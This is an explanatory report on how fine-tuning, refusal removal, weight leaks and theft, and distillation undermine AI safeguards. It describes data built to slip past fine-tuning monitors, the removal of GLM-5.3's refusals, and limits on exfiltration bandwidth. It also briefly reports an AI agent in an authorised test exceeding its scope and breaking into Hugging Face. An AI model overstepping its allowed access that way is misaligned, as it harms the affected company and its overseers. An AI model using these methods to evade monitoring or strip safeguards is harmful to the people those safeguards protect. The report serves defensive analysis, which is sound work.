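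Screening works best on openly harmful data, but a dataset can do damage even if it contains nothing a classifier would flag. Qi and colleagues, for example, weakened refusals with ordinary instruction data. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), written for the UK AI Security Institute, showed that an attacker can deliberately use harmless-looking data to get past the detection systems on OpenAI's API. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, found that a Claude model, given enough attempts, could write data that passed a monitor like the company's own and still made a small research model misaligned.

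Testing a fine-tuned model can reveal damage that was not visible in the training data. OpenAI checks each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and advice on illegal acts, and blocks the model if too many answers in any category fail. Microsoft holds simulated conversations with the model and blocks it on similar grounds. These tests suit cases where a business's training data has accidentally weakened the model's refusals. They are less reliable against deliberate attacks, because an attacker can train a model to pass standard questions and misbehave only under conditions the attacker knows.

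The tests can also stop harmless projects. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a model they were training to plan data analyses had begun to fail the company's safety test. The customer retrained with the same settings on an older dataset that had passed, and that model failed too. According to a reply in the thread, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again.

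### An AI agent as auditor

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, combined checks of the training data and the model. They gave an AI agent the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning, and asked for a danger score from 0 to 10. The agent could form a suspicion from the data and then question both versions of the model to test it.

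The researchers tried this on eight attacks from earlier studies and five harmless fine-tuned models, and audited each one 20 times. Basic content moderation could not detect any of the attacks from the data. With all its tools and a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1% of the harmless audits, the agent caught the attacks in 56.2% of audits. An agent that could only read the data caught 23.1%, and one that could only run a standard safety test caught 19.4%.

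These percentages are fragile because Egler and colleagues had only 100 audits of harmless models for each set of tools, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means a single false alarm. When they gave a version of the agent a tool for summarising the dataset, its detection rate fell from 47.7% to 4.2%, then rose to 56.2% when they also let it run code. Such large changes suggest that a few high scores for harmless models can move the threshold a long way. Some of those scores may have been correct, because well-meant training can weaken a model's safeguards. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, so a current model might do better.

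### Why most alarms would be false

Malicious fine-tuning jobs are probably rare, so providers that screen for them need very low false-alarm rates. OpenAI opened its fine-tuning API for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and later reported that thousands of organisations had used its API to train hundreds of thousands of models. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 jobs, 100 of them malicious. A screen that catches 90% of the malicious jobs and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent ones would flag 90 malicious jobs and 1,998 innocent ones.

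| | Malicious jobs | Innocent jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Passed | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 flags, or about 4%, are right. Innocent jobs outnumber malicious ones 999 to 1, so 2% of the innocent jobs is far more than 90% of the malicious ones. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. A person reviewing every flag for 20 minutes would need about 700 hours.

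The auditing agent would not solve this problem on its own. At the rates Egler and colleagues measured, it would flag about 56 malicious jobs and 999 innocent ones, so about 5% of its flags would be right. It looks more useful as a second check on the 2,088 jobs that the first screen flagged. If its errors were independent of the first screen's, it would flag about 51 malicious jobs and 20 innocent ones. About seven in ten of the remaining flags would then be right, but 49 of the 100 malicious jobs would get through. In practice the errors probably overlap, because the features of a dataset that trigger a classifier may also trigger an agent.

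A provider therefore has to decide what to do with flagged jobs. Rejecting them all would block 1,998 benign jobs to stop 90 malicious ones. The provider could instead let most of them through and monitor the resulting models more closely, which it can do only because it hosts them.

### Watching the model in use

A customer's training data can't change a separate classifier that checks the model's replies, so the classifier keeps working even when fine-tuning has removed the model's refusals. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lists safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and misalignment monitoring among the safeguards the company applies to its services generally, not specifically to fine-tuned models.

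Such a classifier has to recognise harm in the text itself, and bomb-making instructions are easier to recognise than a polite email that is part of a fraud. A stricter classifier also blocks more legitimate work, as Anthropic's customers found when the company tightened the safeguards on Fable 5.

Keeping records to find patterns of misuse can conflict with privacy, especially when customers have trained a model on confidential data. Microsoft runs its safety evaluations in private workspaces and stores only the verdict, without keeping the training data for that purpose. This protects the customer but could leave investigators with less evidence if someone later misuses the model.

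If the provider finds misuse, it can close the account, but this achieves little if the same person can open another. Suppose again that a screen catches 90% of malicious jobs, and that each attempt is independent. Someone who makes seven attempts then has a slightly better than even chance of getting at least one through. Identity checks make it harder to come back after a ban, and they give investigators a name. But they don't show what a customer intends, and they may fail if an attacker uses a front company or breaks into a legitimate customer's account.

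### What customers can still fine-tune

On May 7, 2026, OpenAI announced restrictions on its self-serve fine-tuning. It stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service, and on July 2 it also excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027, but they can keep using their existing models until OpenAI retires the base models.

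OpenAI's stated reasons are commercial. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which the company told developers that fewer uses now require fine-tuning, because newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and prompting is "cheaper and faster". Sawers quotes no safety reason, and OpenAI's published schedule gives no reason. The wind-down will still close one route to misuse.

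The models OpenAI offered for fine-tuning were already well behind its best. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on the developer forum, a customer complained that the only choices were GPT-4.1 and its smaller variants for supervised training and o4-mini for reinforcement training, all from April 2025. Similarly, in February 2025 the strongest Anthropic model that Murphy and colleagues could fine-tune was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. A malicious customer of such a service gets some control over an older model, but not the full control that the developer has over its newest one.

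Other companies still sell fine-tuning of closed models. Sawers reported in May 2026 that business customers could fine-tune Google's Gemini through Google's Vertex AI platform and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Google and Anthropic have not published these models' weights, so customers use their fine-tuned versions on the platforms' servers.

Microsoft offers both closed and open-weight models on its Foundry platform. Microsoft's overview of training methods lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 alongside versions of Llama, its own Phi-4 and several models from the French company Mistral. Microsoft has since added Qwen3 32B, an open-weight Chinese model. In May, Microsoft (2026) made reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 generally available, but with gated access. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) still lists training among the areas with new features in November.

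Customers can sometimes keep fine-tuning a model through another company after its developer stops offering the service. In February 2026, Microsoft told customers that from April it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o. It also said that fine-tuned versions of the model would stop running on March 31, 2027. Customers' access still depends on the company that controls the servers, which can set a final date.

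Thinking Machines gives its customers more control. Its Tinker service, launched in October 2025, trains open-weight models on the company's computers and lets customers download the trained models. The company can check a customer's data and watch the training, but it can't filter, monitor or switch off a copy that the customer runs elsewhere.

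## Downloading and modifying open-weight models

A hotel that downloads an open-weight model can train it on the same questions and answers it would have uploaded to a fine-tuning API, but no provider checks the data first or tests the finished model. The hotel runs the model on a computer it owns or rents, so the developer receives no logs and has no account to close. The hotel can keep using the model for as long as it has a machine to run it on, and this independence from the developer benefits criminals as well as honest businesses.

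### Retraining, editing, merging and republishing

A weight holder can fine-tune a model with any examples or grading rule, as many times as they like. They can also edit the weights directly, without more training. Arditi and colleagues discovered in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Removing that part made models much more willing to answer. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the AI news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) describes this work as part of the scientific foundation for the modified models that people now share online. The finding fits the evidence from fine-tuning that safety training leaves harmful knowledge in the weights and mainly changes whether the model will use it.

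Merging combines separately modified copies of the same model. Suppose one person has trained a copy to write better Portuguese and another has trained a copy to write better software. Each has changed the original weights by some amount, and a third person can add both changes together:

merged weights = original weights + a × (first change) + b × (second change)

The numbers a and b set how strongly each change applies. Merging requires only arithmetic and no training data, but the two changes can interfere with each other, and the result is hard to predict.

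Finally, a weight holder can publish the modified model for others to download, whatever the original licence says about it.

Users are again subject to some outside control when they rely on another company's machines. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can filter and log requests just as a developer can. If someone has the weights and rents computers to run them, the cloud company can close their account, though such companies don't ordinarily read what their customers' models write.

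### Z.ai's two-week delay

GLM-5.3, released in August 2026 by the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai outside China), shows how much post-training can add to a highly capable model's abilities. On *GLM-5.3*, the model's page on the hosting site Hugging Face, Z.ai says that it used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. With a two-hour limit on each task, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of the 869 hacking tasks in ExploitGym, up from 29 for GLM-5.2. Training on this scale costs far more than removing refusals, but a well-funded user with the weights could in principle also make a downloaded model more dangerous than it was at release.

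Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.3's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had been trying to improve that ability by having the model practise security tasks in controlled environments. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that, in the meantime, Z.ai reserved the most sensitive security functions for selected partners and verified users.

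According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed that no Chinese lab had previously given safety reasons in public for delaying the release of weights. The article also reports that Z.ai said it had screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

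Of these protections, only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models that are best at hacking. A delay can still have a lasting benefit, because any software flaw the partners found and fixed in those two weeks stayed fixed after the release.

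### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

On September 29, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The analysis compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. The tests measured how often each model could write an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Vonk (2026) gives the detailed results in *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post about the study.

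| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript | 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) | 56 of 410 attempts (13.7%) |
| Exploits that take full control of open-source programs (100 tasks) | 4% | 6% |

The gaps are too small to show which model is better. A difference of six successes could easily be chance even if all 410 attempts were independent, and they probably weren't, because the first benchmark has only 41 tasks. The two models are close on these tests, but CAISI, a US government evaluation centre, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models on a broader measure. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, both scored zero on the second test.

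In a more realistic trial, an Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The users were experts, so the short supervision times don't show how far a beginner would get.

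Fasano and colleagues then tested the safeguards in a simulated world, trying each of three ways around them in 50 runs. GLM-5.3 complied with the harmful task in 64% of runs when the researchers used misleading wording, and in 92% when they also used their control over how the model generates a reply. With edited weights, it complied in all 50 runs. The edited model may still refuse occasionally, since a model that refused 5% of the time would have about an 8% chance of complying in all 50 runs.

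In a separate test, the original model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests, and the edited one refused between 2% and 12%. The edited model did no worse on science questions, which suggests that its general knowledge was intact. Stokel-Walker reports that someone who uploaded another edited version of GLM-5.3 to Hugging Face advertises a refusal rate of 7.5%. This is the uploader's own claim, but it falls within Anthropic's range.

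The modification took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of GPU time, which cost roughly $4,400. Vonk cites an estimate from a footnote in the study that a team that had done this before would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. Both amounts are very small compared with the cost of producing a model like GLM-5.3, and someone who downloads an already modified version doesn't have to pay for the modification.

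### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk also points out that the study ends with a request for governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Vonk usually argues for running models on one's own computer, and so is not a natural ally of Anthropic, but takes the study's findings seriously in the post.

Z.ai's own tests show that GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking than GLM-5.2, and CAISI, an outside organization, called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date".

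Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models, but according to Vonk, only misleading wording could be tried against both companies' models. Anthropic's API doesn't allow the second technique, and outsiders can't edit Claude's weights because they don't have access to them. The comparison is good evidence that withholding the weights prevents some attacks, but not that Claude's trained refusals would survive editing if Anthropic published the weights.

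Fasano and colleagues also write that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards". That seems harsh, since the model refused more than nine in ten harmful requests in their own test. The description is fairer if "meaningful" means able to withstand a determined user. Z.ai's two weeks of work may have made the unmodified model safer for ordinary users, but people still published modified versions within days.

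### The hardware for a frontier-size model

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, far too many for a laptop. The memory it needs depends on how many bits each weight takes up, so people often compress models by rounding the weights to use fewer bits. At 4 bits, a weight can have only 16 different values before scaling. Rounding makes a model less accurate, but often only slightly.

The table shows the minimum memory needed to hold GLM-5.3's weights and the number of Nvidia H200 chips that requires, at 141 gigabytes of memory per chip.

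| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | H200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,506 gigabytes | 11 |
| 8 | 753 gigabytes | 6 |
| 4 | About 377 gigabytes | 3 |

A model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Data-centre servers often hold eight H200s, with 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves 375 gigabytes free after loading the 8-bit version. At $2 per chip per hour, the rate implied by Anthropic's figures, eight chips cost $16 an hour, or $384 a day. Small companies and many criminals can afford that.

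Training a model usually takes more memory than running it, because the computer also has to store gradients and other intermediate results. But only the person modifying the model needs hardware that can train it. Anyone else can use the modified model on hardware that can run it, which for smaller open-weight models can be an ordinary laptop.

### How one modification reaches many people

Model hubs are websites where people publish and download models, and Hugging Face is the best known. An undated snapshot of GLM-5.3's page there shows 410,074 downloads in a month, and three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones made by other users. Probably far fewer people than that downloaded the model, since one person or automated system can download it many times.

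A hub lets people divide the work. Someone with rented data-centre chips can remove a model's refusals, and someone else can compress the result. A third person can then download a version small enough to run on their own machine without knowing how either step works.

Modifications can also spread as the small add-on files that low-rank adaptation produces. Anyone who already has the original model can download such a file in seconds and apply it. Nearly all of the modified model still comes from the original developer's release.

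Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. ThreatDown, a security company, found more than 6,000 such models and 22 million downloads in 30 days, an average of about 3,700 each. The counts rely on labels that uploaders choose, so they miss modified models that lack them. They also include weak models, and several entries may be differently compressed copies of the same model. The figures are good evidence of demand for models that don't refuse, but they don't show how many could help with a serious attack.

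### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Stokel-Walker notes that a model without refusals was not necessarily designed for any of these purposes. It may answer questions about malicious code because it does not refuse questions on any subject.

In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. But the uploader still had other models on the site with labels such as "unrestricted", and Stokel-Walker found models from other people also advertised for attacks. One uploader claimed to have tested a model by having it produce working ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and left others.

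Even if a hub more consistently enforced a rule based on a model's advertised purpose, the rule would be weak because two files with almost identical weights can have very different descriptions, and the person who downloads a model decides what to use it for. A rule against all models without refusals would be easier to apply, since the hub could test how often each one refuses, but it would also exclude people with legitimate reasons to use them.

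Removing a model from a hub can't delete the copies people have already downloaded, but it can make the model harder to find. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this was different from distributing such models on a mass scale. Without a free download, removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs at least $1,200 and takes some expertise, which would deter a casual user more than an organised group.

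### Reasons to modify a model

Much of what researchers know about fine-tuning comes from people who modified open-weight models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 such models to study emergent misalignment, and Arditi and colleagues needed access to models' internals to learn how refusal works. The developer of a closed model can run such experiments, but outsiders have to trust its account or ask for special access.

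Privacy is another reason to hold the weights. Vonk uses local models for dictation and image generation so that the input never leaves the computer. A hospital or law firm might want to fine-tune a model on confidential records for the same reason, and neither use requires a model without refusals.

Open weights also help people whose languages receive little attention from large developers. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has further trained models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma to work better in South-East Asian languages. This work doesn't require removing safeguards either, but Qi and colleagues found that training on ordinary data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals.

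Models more often refuse security work, because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. In July 2026, an AI agent taking part in an authorised security test went further than intended and broke into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and reconstruct what had happened. Such logs can contain attack code that a hosted model's filters might block, and passwords that a company would not want to send outside the company. A defender with an open-weight model can avoid both problems. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can also benefit defenders.

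Some people object to the refusals themselves. The maker of one tool that removes refusals calls safety training "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine". The objection is strongest when a refusal reflects a government's politics. In February 2025, the AI search company Perplexity published a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects censored in China. Developers also make mistakes about safety, as Anthropic implicitly accepted when it loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards.

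The Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) adds the same toolmaker's claim that most demand for models without safeguards comes from legitimate research. The claim may be true, but download counts can't confirm it, because they don't record what people do with the models. Woodward accepts that the models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the potential benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release.

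Arditi told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" about the technique. Arditi reportedly wants researchers to look for a middle way between models that the developer controls completely and models with almost every restriction removed, so that users could customise a model without removing all of its safeguards. That would suit the hospital and the language researchers, who don't need a model that helps with ransomware. It would be harder to satisfy a security researcher who needs working attack code to test a defence, because a criminal could make the same request.

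## Leaked and stolen model weights

Z.ai had two weeks to test GLM-5.3 and let partners fix software flaws before it published the weights. A developer whose weights leak gets no such period. It hasn't chosen the model for release, may never have tested how dangerous a modified version could be, and hasn't warned the people who would have to defend against one.

The developer's classifiers, logs and account bans run on its own servers, so they don't cover copies of the model that have been leaked or released. A developer that plans a release can prepare by strengthening the model's trained refusals or keeping dangerous material out of the training data, but one that expects to host its model forever has less reason to do either. A licence doesn't help much, because someone who has stolen a model is unlikely to obey its terms.

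Weights are also useless without a program that arranges the numbers in the right structure. Developers that release a model usually publish this program too, but a thief may have to steal or reconstruct it. Getting the program was not much of an obstacle in the three best-known leaks.

### NovelAI's image generator, October 2022

NovelAI sells subscriptions to AI tools for writing stories and making pictures. In early October 2022 it launched an anime image generator, which it had made by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, an image model with public weights. On October 6, someone broke into the company's code repositories. NovelAI announced the breach the next day and said the leak included proprietary software and source code.

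The weights leaked too, and people shared them through BitTorrent, where downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central copy for a company to delete. Hobbyists soon ran the generator on their own computers without a subscription. They also merged it with other versions of Stable Diffusion. Anything V3, a popular anime model from later that year, is widely believed to derive from the leaked weights, so some people probably used NovelAI's work without knowing it.

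NovelAI could secure its repositories but could not get the model back. It stayed in business by training better models and selling access to them.

### Meta's LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on February 24, 2023. CyberScoop reported that Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. Each approved researcher received a full copy, so Meta had to trust all of them not to share it. On March 3, a download link appeared on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and copies spread through BitTorrent. Someone proposed adding the link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

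Meta had already published the code for running LLaMA. About a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that could run a compressed version on a laptop. LLaMA had no refusals to remove, because it was a pre-trained text predictor that Meta had not yet turned into an assistant.

In mid-March, researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600, and called the result Alpaca. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. The article notes the irony that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's rules while bad actors would use the leaked copy.

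Meta asked websites to take down leaked copies of LLaMA, but in July 2023 it published the model's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially.

### Mistral's "miqu", January 2024

On January 28, 2024, an account called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model to Hugging Face without explanation, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. The Decoder reported that in early tests by users, it matched or beat the best model published by the French company Mistral. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 scored higher.

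Three days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed in a post that the model was Mistral's. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access for leaking a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2 (post reproduced in Dataconomy, 2024). A watermark could help a developer identify which customer leaked a file, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the file.

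Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face upload suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", according to Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance* (2024). He did not demand that Hugging Face remove the upload. Users converted the compressed file into a format they could train, although this could not restore the precision lost in compression. They then merged the model with other descendants of Llama 2, which had the same structure. One of the merges, Midnight Miqu, became popular for writing fiction.

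Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because it already had a better model on the way. NovelAI and Meta also moved on to newer models. A newer model limits the commercial damage from a leak, but it wouldn't make a leaked model that could write working exploits for common software any less dangerous.

### RAND's five security levels

The three leaks came from a break-in, a group of approved researchers and a customer's employee. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) cover these routes and others in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. They identify 38 ways to attack, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff, and estimate which attackers could manage each one. They also define five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

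| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Approximate resources of those attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
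| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Many of the recommended protections reduce the number of places and people an attacker could target. For example, a developer can keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and give fewer employees access. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by FAR.AI, says weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although this is becoming less common.

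The same speaker notes that the leading laboratories don't publicly state their levels on this scale, so outsiders have to estimate them. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how well the company should protect models with particular dangerous abilities, but these recommendations don't measure its current security. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had designed its stronger protections to stop most non-state attackers. It excluded state-backed attackers and sophisticated insiders from that claim, which puts its aim at roughly level 3.

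Level 5 still seems far off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is only a first revision of the requirements for a data centre that could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

### Twenty-two hours to send a terabyte

The size of a large model helps protect it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that sends 100 megabits a second, copying it takes:

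8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 100,000,000 bits a second = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

A thief could halve the time needed to steal a model's weights by first compressing them from 8 bits to 4 bits each. A developer can have a much larger effect, lengthening that time by limiting how fast data may leave the system that holds the weights.

| Outgoing limit | 1 terabyte | 0.5 terabytes, after compression |
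|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days |

Such a limit is practical because text needs little bandwidth. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and each token takes four bytes, one conversation needs 1,600 bits a second. A 100-megabit connection could carry about 62,500 conversations at once, though formatting and encryption would reduce that number considerably.

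The limit needs an alarm, because without one the thief can have the whole file by the next day. If a security team notices an unusual transfer after two hours and cuts the connection, the thief has only 9% of the file, which isn't enough to run the model.

Anthropic announced early limits of this kind in May 2025. A limit has to cover every network connection out of the system, since a thief who could use ten servers at 100 megabits a second each would need only about two hours to copy the weights. Developers also need some fast connections to copy weights between data centres. Limits on network traffic can't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a pocket-sized 1-terabyte drive.

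Another security gap is that small files can be stolen quickly. A company that adapts a public model with low-rank adaptation might have only 35 megabytes of its own changes to protect, and a thief could copy them in about three seconds at 100 megabits per second.

### The October 2026 incidents

Two security incidents at leading laboratories became public in October 2026. The first began around September 30, when OpenAI found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that an FBI investigation led to the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on October 9. The Chinese outlet Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. OpenAI reported no indication that anyone had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer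 data.

Someone can also steal a developer's methods for training better models. A developer can secure weights as a file, but its methods are spread across documents, code and employees' memories, and a short conversation picked up by a microphone may be enough to give one away. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to attack such knowledge. A rival who learned a method would still have to pay for the training, so this kind of theft gives less immediate control than a copy of the weights.

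In the second incident, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, broke into Anthropic's business systems. Their AI agents got in through third-party software in less than 12 hours (Abdullahi, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, 2026). The agents reached data from the sales, human resources and IT systems, including meeting notes, pay details and Slack messages (AiSeek, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours*, 2026). Anthropic said the researchers did not access model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed off the access the same day.

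The intrusion shows why a developer would want to keep weights on systems separate from its ordinary business software. But an attacker could still use a message or meeting note to find out who has access to the weights.

Both companies were reporting on their own security, and outsiders can't easily check their claims. No theft of weights from a leading laboratory's most capable models appears to have been publicly confirmed by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a state that stole weights would have strong reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not notice. The three earlier leaks became known because someone posted the files.

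### What distillation copies

A rival can also get part of a model's value without its weights. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model to imitate them. This is often ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with the teacher's replies as the desired answers. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Stanford researchers used the same method to train Alpaca on text from an OpenAI model.

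The student keeps its own weights and structure and learns only from the teacher's answers. A stolen copy would have all of the original's abilities, including those nobody had thought to ask about. The distiller also needs a capable model to start from and enough chips to train it, but can release the student under its own name, and the student contains no copied file for an investigator to find.

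The teacher model's written reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the student model how to reach an answer, so Anthropic now has Claude summarise its internal reasoning before responding.

The system-level safeguards around the teacher don't pass to the student. The trained refusals might, if the collected answers include them, but the distiller can leave those answers out. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) therefore warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's protections. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that distillation can help a student gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything.

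The developer of a distilled model can add its own safeguards. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of using distillation to improve its models' abilities, including hacking, before it released GLM-5.3. But the unmodified GLM-5.3 refused most clearly harmful requests in Anthropic's tests.

### 151 million exchanges

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September it had accused seven companies, and the numbers were much larger.

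| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The periods differ, so the table does not rank the companies fairly. DeepSeek's daily rate, for example, was more than three times Moonshot's. The other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax, allegedly obtained exchanges through resellers or a disguised service of their own.

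At its peak, Alibaba's operation ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Developers can't stop this by limiting outgoing data, because the answers are the product they sell. Instead, they look for suspicious patterns across many accounts. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect distillation attempts and can require suspicious users to verify their identity. These defences don't cover conversations that a reseller has already recorded. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as harder to stop than direct attacks.

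Safeguards against misuse can also hinder distillation. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to collect hacking answers from Claude Fable, gave up because the cybersecurity safeguards made the results worse, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

### How much Chinese models owe to distillation

US officials think Chinese AI companies rely heavily on distilling American models. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) called distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' AI development. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained through distillation. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that similarly found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models.

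The agencies' account lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out after that period. This discrepancy doesn't refute the main accusation, but it is a reason to treat the details with care. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses.

Better evidence comes from what happened when distillation became harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on November 26 that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One anonymous source attributed the delay partly to American companies' improved safeguards, which suggests distillation was making a real difference. But three days earlier, Z.ai had released GLM-5.4, and it says a new design lets that model match the performance of models about three to four times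 its size. If so, its own engineers are also making progress.

People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's February accusations as part of a long debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Using fake accounts and stolen payment cards is clearly fraud. Training on another model's answers is harder to classify, since companies and universities have done it openly for years, sometimes against the provider's terms.

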